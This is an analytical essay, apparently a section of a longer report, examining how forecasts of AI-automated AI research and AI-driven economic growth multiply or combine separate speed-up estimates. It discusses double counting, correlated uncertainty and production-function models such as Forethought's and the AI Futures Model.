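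Much of the gap comes from researcher 3. Researchers 1, 3 and 5 gave numbers for all four sources. The geometric midpoints of their answers multiply to 1.9x for researcher 1, 1.5x for researcher 5 and about 2,800x for researcher 3. If the average of 14x includes the 2,800x, replacing it with researcher 3's direct answer of 20x would lower the average to about 5x. Researchers 2 and 4's separate answers also seem to multiply to more than their direct ones, but they answered partly in words, so their products depend on how one converts the words to numbers.

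Researcher 3's separate answers can't all be independent gains. The past project had taken eight months, and at 2,800x the copies would finish it in about two hours. Researcher 3's own optimistic estimate was two to seven days, a speed-up of roughly 35x to 120x.

Researcher 2 also listed four gains of 2x each, from lower-precision arithmetic, architecture, data curation and optimisers. Including them would raise that person's product 16-fold. But they probably describe more efficient training, which is a result of research, so they don't belong in an estimate of research speed.

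Most of the separate answers also cover only part of the research process. Unless the interviewee said otherwise, Forethought treats them as speed-ups for the experimental part of a project, which leaves out the 30-fold speed-up in everything else. This may be why the product of researcher 5's separate answers, 1.5x, is lower than the direct answer of 3x. Suppose experiments take half of a project's time, and researcher 5's gains from fewer bugs, better design and smaller experiments make that half about 1.4 times as fast. If the other half goes 30 times as fast and better allocation speeds up the whole project by 5%, the total is 2.8x, close to the direct answer.

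The direct answers could also be too low. Interviewees gave them before the interviewers went through the list of possible gains, and the script didn't invite anyone to revise an answer afterwards. Most of the five saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. Someone thinking about that queue might start from a modest number and adjust it too little. The direct answers also vary with the period asked about. Researcher 4's speed-up falls from 10x for three years of progress to about 3x for ten years, while researcher 5's rises from 3x to between 5x and 10x.

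Overlap explains the very large products better than anchoring does, because researcher 3's separate answers are inconsistent with their own estimate for a real project. The 14x figure is therefore a poor estimate of the total gain. The 5x figure is more believable, but it is based on five quick judgements, some of which could be too low.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on a larger set of interviews, conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. These don't provide a replacement, because they were mainly about risks and policy and used a looser definition of ASARA, as AI that can contribute meaningfully to the development of leading models. Academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Forethought's interviewees all came from such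 companies, so both the 5x and the 14x could be higher than a broader sample would give, but this wouldn't explain the difference between them.

### Correlated uncertainty

Correlated uncertainty is easy to mistake for double counting. A forecaster who misjudges how much compute labs waste will probably be wrong about several gains, so the errors are correlated. But if switching to smaller experiments leaves a lab with less waste to remove, the gains themselves overlap, and counting both in full is double counting. Ignoring overlap makes the central estimate too high, while ignoring positive correlation mainly makes the calculated range too narrow.

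For the superhuman coder's five factors, the median is 5.8x at any correlation, but the 90% interval changes considerably.

| Correlation between each pair of factors | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.4x to 10x |
| 0.5 | 2.4x to 14x |
| 1 (perfect correlation) | 1.9x to 18x |

The mean also rises, from about 6.2x with independent factors to 7.4x with perfect correlation, because the high end of the range moves further from the median than the low end does.

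Overlap would lower the 5.8x itself. A rough way to see how much the total relies on compounding is to add the midpoint gains instead of multiplying them:

1 + 1.12 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.28 − 0.11 ≈ 3.4x

Adding the gains doesn't correct for overlap, because it still counts two gains in full when they save the same chip-hours. If the four gains overlapped completely, only the largest would count, and the total after the loss of diversity would be about 1.9x.

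AI Futures Project's later model assumes that how quickly AI improves at coding is correlated with how quickly it improves at research taste. Partly for this reason, simulations in which coding is automated early also tend to have fast takeoffs. In 17% of all simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's effect on research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. This happens in 35% of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Sampling every parameter independently would hide part of this connection.

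A single correction can mix double counting with the separate problem of multiplying high-end estimates. Forethought's later paper estimates how much more efficiently AI could eventually learn than people do. It lists seven improvements, including better data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints and better learning algorithms. The high ends of their ranges multiply to about 10^14. Forethought lowered this to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. Some overlap is plausible because escaping the brain's physical constraints allows new learning rules, which could also count as better algorithms. But multiplying all seven high ends in effect assumes that the factors are perfectly correlated. If the ranges are 90% intervals and the factors are independent, the upper end of the combined range is only about 10^11 before any allowance for overlap. Most of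 the reduction would therefore be justified even if the seven improvements did not overlap.

### Adding one gain at a time

A forecaster can find overlaps by introducing the gains one at a time, estimating each for a lab that already has the earlier ones, and recording which resource each one saves. For example, a lab might spend 1,000 chip-hours a week on experiments. If runs with bugs use 400 of them and sound runs use another 100 after their results are clear, the lab needs only 500.

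The lab can make three changes. It can catch bugs before launch. It can monitor its runs, stopping sound ones once the result is clear and faulty ones a quarter of the way through. And it can halve the size of the experiments that use half of its compute.

| Change | Gain compared with today's lab | Gain after the changes above | Chip-hours needed for the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch bugs before launch | 1.67x | 1.67x | 600 |
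| Watch runs and stop them early | 1.67x | 1.2x | 500 |
| Run half of the work at half size | 1.33x | 1.33x | 375 |
| All three | 3.7x | 2.7x | 375 |

Once the lab catches every bug before launch, early stopping saves 100 chip-hours instead of 400. If the lab had introduced early stopping first, early stopping would have been credited with 1.67x and catching bugs with 1.2x, but the total would still be 2.7x. The order changes how much credit each gain gets but not the total, provided that each estimate accounts for the gains before it.

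The 2.7x still has to be converted into a growth multiplier. All three changes save chips, so they enter the production function as 2.7 times as much useful compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, research would go about 1.6 times as fast. The next shortage could be in interpreting results, since there are now 2.7 times as many to interpret.

The record should also include how people divide their time, as Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output illustrates. If coding and other research work can replace each other fairly easily (σ = 2), the 8x would mean that people write 4.8 times as much code per hour and spend 83% of their time coding, up from 50%. A forecaster who multiplied the 8x by a further gain for longer coding hours would count those hours twice, and would also miss that they came out of other work.

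AI 2027's step-by-step method, which gave 26x, mostly follows this procedure, except in its estimate for skill. The survey respondents compared researchers at their own company, but the forecast applies their answer to a workforce that is already 30 times as fast and 30 times as large. Skill could add less there, because extra thought has already prevented many bad experiments. It could also add more, because each worker has far fewer chips, which makes choosing the right experiment more important.

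The last step is to compare the product with a direct estimate of the total, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the product. If the two differ widely, the forecaster should look for the cause before averaging them. An interviewer could have told researcher 3 that the separate answers implied two hours for an eight-month project, and asked which of them to change. Repeating the direct question after the list of gains would test for anchoring. People who then raised their direct answers had probably overlooked a gain, and people who lowered their separate answers had probably counted one twice.

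If the product of the listed gains is lower than the direct estimate, the list may omit a gain. Forethought's interviewees mentioned several possible sources of gains besides bugs, design, size and allocation. A company could fine-tune many specialised models, which takes little compute, or train new models on the combined output of huge teams of AI workers. It could also have AI workers earn money to buy more chips, though a forecast that holds compute fixed should exclude that gain.

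Before adding a gain that seems to be missing, a forecaster has to check whether an existing entry already covers it. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model leaves out the shift towards research that needs less compute, so including it would add something new. But AI 2027's list for the superhuman coder already includes this shift under smaller experiments, so a separate entry there would count it twice.

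## Do explicit production models combine the effects better?

A forecaster can avoid much of this checking by writing equations for how a lab turns labour and chips into better software. Every gain must then enter through one of the inputs, and gains that depend on the same scarce chips share a single limit. Forethought's model (August 2025) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025) take this approach. They prevent some double counting, but their results depend heavily on a few numbers that researchers have mostly had to guess.

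### Three equations for software progress

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Houlden, describes a lab in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Leaving out constants that only set the units, it consists of three equations:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

L = S

Research input R combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C, and α is the weight of labour. The second equation gives how fast the software level S improves. Its exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software gets better. In the third equation, better software supplies proportionally more labour for research, because software counts as twice as good when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many AI workers on the same chips.

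Progress speeds up if λα is greater than β. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of research by 2^(λα), because it adds labour, and by 2^(−β), because the next ideas are harder to find. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long. With the model's median values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. The ratio λα/β is r, the measure of returns to research, and here it equals 0.3/0.25 = 1.2.

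### From 900 times the labour to 15x or 7.7x

The same equations give an initial speed-up for ASARA, which supplies 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast. Forethought applies the parallelisation penalty to the number of researchers but not to their speed:

30^(αλ) × 30^α = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The paper prints the first exponent as α^λ, which must be a slip, since that would give 9.4 instead of 2.8.

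The model's second equation raises all research input to the power of λ, so the penalty applies to faster thinking too. With the same median values, it gives 900^0.3, or about 7.7x. The 15x figure suits ASARA better, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The 7.7x is close to Forethought's median of 8x, but Forethought chose that median for other reasons.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows replace the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function that has equal weights.

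| Assumption | Penalty on numbers only | Penalty on all research input |
|---|---|---|
| Median values | 15x | 7.7x |
| Labour weight α of 1/3 | 6.1x | 3.9x |
| Labour weight α of 2/3 | 38x | 15x |
| λ of 0.4 | 11x | 3.9x |
| λ of 0.8 | 21x | 15x |
| No penalty (λ = 1) | 30x | 30x |
| ρ of −0.2 | 7.5x | 4.0x |
| ρ of −1 | 2.0x | 1.5x |

β doesn't appear in the table because it only matters once software starts to improve. Everything else matters a lot. The labour weight of 0.5 is an assumption about how much of software progress comes from thinking and how much from experiments, and moving it between a third and two-thirds changes the answer by a factor of four to six.

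Forethought's simulations draw the initial speed-up from a range of 2x to 32x instead of calculating it from the production function. Forethought chose this range by judgement, informed by several estimates, including the 15x. The simulations separately draw λα, the exponent on labour, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. Under the model's second equation, 900 times the labour would give a 2.8x speed-up at the lowest exponent and 59x at the highest, but a simulation can combine the lowest exponent with a 32x speed-up. The equations determine only what happens after ASARA arrives.

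### The value of r comes from another list of factors

The later course of a simulation depends mostly on r, and Forethought estimate r by adjusting a measured value step by step.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and other work after the main training | 4 |
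| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

These factors are again estimated separately and may overlap. Two of the reductions follow from the assumption that the number of chips stays fixed. One concerns the number of experiments, and the other concerns easy discoveries that become available only at a new scale. But a lab with growing compute would get both benefits from the same chips, and historical data may not separate them. If the two reductions overlapped completely, only the larger one would count, and r would be about 1.6 instead of 1.2.

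That matters because 1.2 is barely above the threshold of 1. The model also lowers r by a constant amount with each doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. If r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings to that limit, compared with the first three-eighths if r starts at 1.6, and then slows down.

Using its full ranges, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone delivers at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it delivers at least ten. A variant of the model accounts for the time new training runs take. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, the lab uses one extra doubling of software to halve the length of training runs. This hardly changes the probabilities, partly because the adjustment also softens the later slowdown.

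### From coding tasks to experiments in the AI Futures Model

Forethought uses a single quantity for labour that covers coding, planning and judgement. The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste and lets computing power grow. The AI Futures Project chose this design because it expects any self-sustaining acceleration to come mainly from better research taste.

The model starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks done by AI rises along an S-shaped curve. The tasks substitute poorly for each other, with a ρ of −2. If AI does half of them at no cost and programmers spread themselves over the rest, total coding labour rises to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times its old level, compared with the 2x that Amdahl's law would allow.

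Next comes the parallelisation penalty. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so 100 times as much labour counts for only 10 times as much. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of about 0.65. The two then enter a CES function that gives the lab's output of experiments:

X = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour alone, w is the weight of compute, and ρ has a median of about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on experiments even with unlimited coding labour. Lifland puts that ceiling at roughly 15x, which implies a w of about 0.66. The table uses this value to trace a coding gain through the model, with compute held fixed and AI labour abundant on every task AI can do.

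| Coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After parallelisation penalty | Output of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x | 1.7x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x | 2.7x |
| 99.99% | 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 5.2x |
| All, with unlimited labour | No limit | No limit | 15x |

Automating 90% of coding thus gives the lab only 1.7 times as many experiments. At this point, ten times the experiment compute would multiply the output of experiments by 2.6, whereas ten times the coding labour would multiply it by 1.5. With a tenth of its compute, the lab would run at about 36% of its normal pace, which is close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in AI 2027. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both figures come from the same group of forecasters.

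### How research taste enters

Research taste multiplies the output of experiments directly:

research effort = taste × X

This is the only case where two gains in the pace of research multiply fully. If the lab runs 1.7 times as many experiments and learns three times as much from each, its research effort rises 5.1-fold, however scarce its chips are.

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the top 0.1% a taste of 3.7, with taste following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. As effective compute grows, AI's taste rises on the same scale. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, and the lab's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs. At first this average rises slowly, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. Once AI surpasses nearly everyone, the lab's taste rises as fast as AI's does.

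On this curve, the average person has about 1.09 times the taste of the median person. Bringing the whole lab up to the top level therefore multiplies research effort by 3.7/1.09, or about 3.4. A plain average may understate the lab's current taste, since the best researchers often choose directions for everyone else. In that case, the lab has less to gain from AI at their level.

The curve is an extrapolation beyond the human range. An AI system three times as far above the median as the top 0.1% would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, before the model's limits on taste reduce it. The developers asked 12 people about differences between researchers. The answers suggest that each step up the scale multiplies taste by about the same factor within the human range, but they can't show whether this continues above it. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland raised the 3.7 to 4 in August 2026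 after seeing a forthcoming evaluation of research taste from P-Zero Research. That change raises taste by 8% at the top of the human range and by 26% at three times that distance from the median.

Research effort then becomes software progress:

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1 − β)

Better software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and these in turn lead to better software. The developers ask whether taste alone could keep this cycle accelerating, without more chips or better coding. It could if each doubling of effective compute improved taste enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This condition holds in 38% of simulations. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took only about 70% as long as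 the last.

### Why the expected speed-ups before full automation shrank

AI Futures Project attributes the three- to five-year delay in its forecast for full coding automation mainly to how its new model treats automation, more than to new evidence. In the comparison that gives a five-year difference, modeling smaller effects from AI help before the superhuman coder arrives accounts for about two years. Adding experiment compute, projecting slower growth in staff and chips, and revising parameters (mostly for the trend in AI's coding abilities) each account for another year.

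The two years have two causes. The first is that the old timelines model treated level gains as growth gains. It implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the new model, the lab runs through the easier ideas sooner and then faces harder ones. With the model's median β of about 0.315, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually makes software about 9 times (2^(1/0.315)) as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but growth gradually returns to its old rate unless effort keeps rising faster than before.

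The second cause is how the models interpolate speed-ups between today's AI and the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that AI halfway to that milestone would give half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so an eventual 5x would mean about 2.2x at the halfway point. A programming error inflated the values further. Correcting it accounts for half of the difference in these early speed-ups between the models, and the new interpolation method accounts for the rest. As the table above shows, a production function gives low values here because neither faster AI nor more copies can raise the output of experiments much while people still do half of the coding.

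### Later updates changed the dates more than the equations

The first revisions to the forecast made few changes to the production function. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters now assumed that it doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

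The August 2026 update added a way to set the date of the automated coder without using time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's medians as an uplift of 2x today and 20x at the automated coder, with the part above 1 doubling every 5 months. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

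The full model puts uplift at the automated coder at 32x instead, but using that figure would add less than four months. The assumed uplift today matters more. If it were only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

Accounting for training time slowed takeoff somewhat in the same update but had almost no effect in Forethought's analysis. But Forethought adjusted only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, so the two results measure different effects.

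### Does a simpler model give the same answer?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa gives this as a reason for building a model with only eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its main equation is

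dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and ζ (zeta) is the exponent on compute. People work only on the remaining tasks, as under Amdahl's law, and AI never takes over quite all of them. The labour and compute terms form a Cobb-Douglas function, and research taste has no separate role.

In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035. That figure includes growth in chips and human staff, so it isn't a growth multiplier in the sense takeoff forecasters use. At 99% automation the labour term is 100 times as large, but it is raised to the power α, which METR's ranges put between about 0.1 and 0.35. AI therefore directly makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast, with chips, staff and software held fixed.

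Kwa argues that the choice between Cobb-Douglas and CES matters little in this model because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times the labour gives 3.2x under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9x under CES with a ρ of −0.15. With 100 times the labour, the results already differ noticeably, at 10x and 6.8x, and with ASARA's 900 times they are 30x and 13x. A rough production function can therefore be adequate for the years before full automation, when chips and labour grow together, but badly wrong for a takeoff with fixed chips. Kwa limits the model to timelines because it leaves out the superhuman taste that could make a takeoff faster.

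### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Both recent models simplify Davidson's 2023 model, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out mathematically. It has three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and each has its own level of automation. Output in one period determines the capital and compute available in the next, so AI that improves chips or grows the economy also speeds up AI research. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and the median result was 3.6 years.

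Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds investment decisions. One module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, another determines which tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each, and a third calculates economic output. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how to divide compute between training better models and running more copies of existing ones. This division prevents a different kind of double counting, in which the same chips are counted as making the AI workforce more capable and larger at the same time.

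The models' wider scope leaves them less detailed. *GATE* reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the supply of data. Neither *GATE* nor the Full Takeoff Model has a separate quantity for research taste, which AI Futures Project considers the most important one after full automation. The results also depend strongly on inputs that go out of date. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI around 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

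### Shared limits and guessed parameters

A production function handles compute clearly better than AI 2027's lists do. Those lists included flexible prioritisation twice, for a gain of up to 9x, and nothing in the arithmetic prevented it. In the AI Futures Model, extra coders, faster coders and longer working hours all increase coding labour, and together they can't raise the output of experiments above a single ceiling. Splitting coding speed into five components instead of two doesn't raise that ceiling.

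Overlap can still enter when forecasters estimate the parameters. If the estimates for unlimited coding labour and for better taste both include avoiding the same failed runs, the model counts that gain twice, just as a list would. The equations don't show this, so a forecaster has to check what people meant each estimate to include.

The ceiling on experiments is also very uncertain. The developers' 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to about 200x. To reach AI 2027's 25x for the superhuman AI researcher, top human taste throughout the lab supplies a factor of about 3.4, and a larger output of experiments must supply the other factor of 7.4. With compute and the other values unchanged, the lab would need about 4,000 times its present coding labour if the ceiling is 200x, about 260 million times as much if it is 15x, and could not get there with any amount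 if it is 2x.

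## How are gains in physical and economic output combined?

Forecasts for the wider economy combine gains in two main ways. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains in manual work and conclude that AI could raise physical output about tenfold. Many economists instead weight the gain on each task by the task's share of the economy. Their estimates of the extra output over the next several years range from less than 1% to about a third.

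### The three factors behind the tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar describe a period in which AI has taken over cognitive work but robots can't yet replace manual workers. People wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them as they work. AI also improves factory processes and coordinates large projects.

| Factor | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
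| More productive workers | 2x | Two studies of workers, which imply 1.6x and 1.9x |
| Better-run organisations | 3x | Three papers on firms, which imply 1.7x to 3.7x |
| More manual workers | 2x | No study |

The 2x for better workers comes from differences between people in the same firm. In a study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean output. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in a thousand, produces 1.6 times the mean. A similar study gives 1.9x. Wages for American labourers range from $13 to $26 an hour, also a factor of 2.

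The tenfold estimate depends heavily on the bell curve assumption. Elsewhere in the essay, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which a worker three standard deviations above average is 25 times as productive as the median. If productivity in manual work varied that much, the first factor alone would exceed the tenfold estimate.

The estimate for firms uses two standard deviations instead of three, on the reasoning that AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but would take much longer to improve its equipment. The last factor is a guess that cognitive workers who switch to manual work "could easily" double physical output.

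They started from a gap of 2x to 6x between average and top manual workers, then rounded it up because AI might take people beyond today's best human performance and because the switch from office work would add labour. Only the added labour has its own row in the table. The three factors multiply to 12, which they report as about 10x. The difference is well within the uncertainty, since the low and high ends of the studies, with the same 2x for extra workers, give a range of 5.4x to 14x.

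### Overlap and fixed equipment

The 3x for firms may overlap with the 2x for workers, since a firm can be unusually productive partly because it hires better people or trains them well. Suppose workers at the top firms are 1.3 times as productive as average. Better organisation then accounts for only 3/1.3 = 2.3x, which is all a firm can still gain once AI has brought every worker up to the top level. Davidson and Hadshar make no deduction for this overlap. Differences between firms don't inflate the 2x, since the studies behind it compare people within a firm.

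The third factor does not account for equipment. If a factory doubles its staff but keeps the same machines, output less than doubles. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponent on labour is labour's share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 60% for the United States, so doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5x.

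More productive workers run into the same limit. One fast worker can make more use of a shared machine, but if everyone works twice as fast, they all need more machine time. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, supply four times the labour and multiply output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3. The table applies these corrections in sequence.

| Calculation | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
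| Three factors as published | 12x |
| Extra workers share the existing equipment | 9.1x |
| Faster workers also share the existing equipment | 6.9x |
| Firm factor reduced to 2.3x for overlap | 5.3x |

The losses from fixed equipment would be smaller where machines sit unused for part of the week. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, but estimated, with an AI model's help, that light manufacturing runs about 100 of the week's 168 hours. Night shifts could therefore give light manufacturing up to 1.7 times as much machine time. The losses also shrink as firms buy more equipment.

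The same reader doubted that the economy could make ten times as much of its current products, partly because it would run short of materials. But a tenfold increase seemed feasible to them if factories switched to more valuable products, such as robots, which use much less material than cars. On this view, the 10x makes more sense as an increase in the value of output than in the number of goods.

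Doubling the number of manual workers would also be a very large shift. According to Korinek and colleagues, cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of American workers, so about 60% of those workers would have to switch to double employment in all other occupations. In their most extreme scenario for 2030, cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, but many of the displaced workers are still looking for jobs, and employment elsewhere rises by only about 13%. That scenario automates about half of cognitive work. A larger shift could follow if AI took over the rest, but the doubling would arrive later than the AI that makes it possible.

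### Would poorer countries gain more than tenfold?

Another reader argued that the estimate could be too low, because it compares workers who do similar jobs in the same industry, and productivity differs far more across countries. A company could hire low-skilled workers in India at low wages and use cheap AI advice to make them very productive. The reader expected a gain of more than 10x if the estimate covered all countries, but added that poor institutions might limit the gain and that the United States might share its most capable AI with only a few allies.

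Davidson agreed that the estimate might be too conservative for other countries and said it made more sense for the United States. He also agreed that something other than workers' ability may limit output in poorer countries. He was unsure whether AI instruction could bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best.

The cross-country gap is therefore a poor guide to what AI direction can add. A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one gains better roads, power supplies, machines and courts as well as better management. AI advice could quickly provide some of that better management, but most of the rest would take years of investment.

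### Why the tenfold gain would stop

If the tenfold gain took five years, output would grow by about 58% a year, because 10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58. Over ten years, it would grow by about 26% a year. That growth would then end unless something else sustained it, because AI can bring a worker up to the best standard only once, and an office worker can move to a factory only once. Investment in new equipment would continue to add some growth for a while, but the supply of people wouldn't grow with it.

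Robots remove this limit because they can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the stock of physical capital could double, using American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half its physical capital. If all of that output were new machines and factories, the stock would double in about two years. AI should shorten this time by directing the work. Multiplying their estimated gains for workers and firms gives 2 × 3 = 6x, which would reduce the doubling time to about four months. They consider 6x too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly, and use 2x to 4x instead, which gives six months to a year.

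Better management counts as a level gain when it helps a fixed number of people produce more, and as a growth gain when it helps machines multiply faster. The growth rate could rise as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries.

### Weighting each gain by its share of the economy

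*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect from the fraction of tasks it changes and the average saving on each. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs from the 2024 draft of Acemoglu's paper. AI could help with 20% of American tasks, and within ten years companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those (4.6% of all tasks), saving 27% of labour costs on each.

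The total saving is 0.046 × 0.27, or about 1.2% of labour costs. Since labour makes up somewhat more than half of all costs, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Other economists use the same kind of formula and get far larger results. Cunningham reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs from the research literature and reached a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. A 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumes that AI makes all cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives 18%, or 25 times Acemoglu's total. Acemoglu assumes almost the same gain on each task (27%), so nearly all of the difference between these two forecasts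 comes from how much work AI is assumed to improve.

Korinek and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, treat adoption as a separate factor:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × adoption × gain per task

Adoption is the fraction of the affected work that people or companies do with AI. The gain per task is expressed as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 multiplies productivity by 1.57. In the middle scenario for 2030, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%.

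| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on tasks done with AI | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
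| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because automated work needs computers and other capital, and the economy builds more of them. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. With everything else unchanged, the GDP gain in that scenario ranges from 21% if investors are slow to supply more capital to 43% if they supply any amount at the usual return.

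Korinek and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek said that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are increasing.

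The model leaves out robots and any other AI help with physical tasks, so it can't be used to test the tenfold estimate directly. Research also plays a small role in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, faster innovation raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, partly because research in the model doesn't make AI more capable. Any such improvement has to be included in the assumed gain per task.

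### How much depends on the combining rule?

The modest and extreme scenarios use the same rule, so the gap between them comes from their inputs. The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many affected tasks, 3 times the adoption and 2.7 times the gain per task, so its productivity gain is about 20 times as large.

The next table keeps those inputs and changes only σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It uses the model's exact productivity formula but leaves out the small effect of innovation.

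| σ | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (used in the scenarios) | 0.7% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 20% | 84% |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the extreme result by a factor of 1.7, much less than the 20-fold effect of the inputs. The combination rule matters about as much as the inputs only when the elasticity is very high.

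The rule matters more once AI does whole categories of work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* considers AI that can do every task a person could do from home, about 34% of all job tasks. It assumes that there are 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, most of them AI, and that half of the people AI displaces move to other tasks. With the same AI abilities, GDP doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10.

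Epoch AI favours the high value partly because of evidence from the pandemic. American GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, a modest drop considering that roughly a third of workers had moved to remote work. But the small drop may only mean that many office jobs can be done from home, so it is weak evidence that extra remote workers could make up for a shortage of builders or nurses. Studies of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other mostly give values between 1 and 3, and perhaps 4 after a correction for publication bias, which are well above 0.5 but far below 10.

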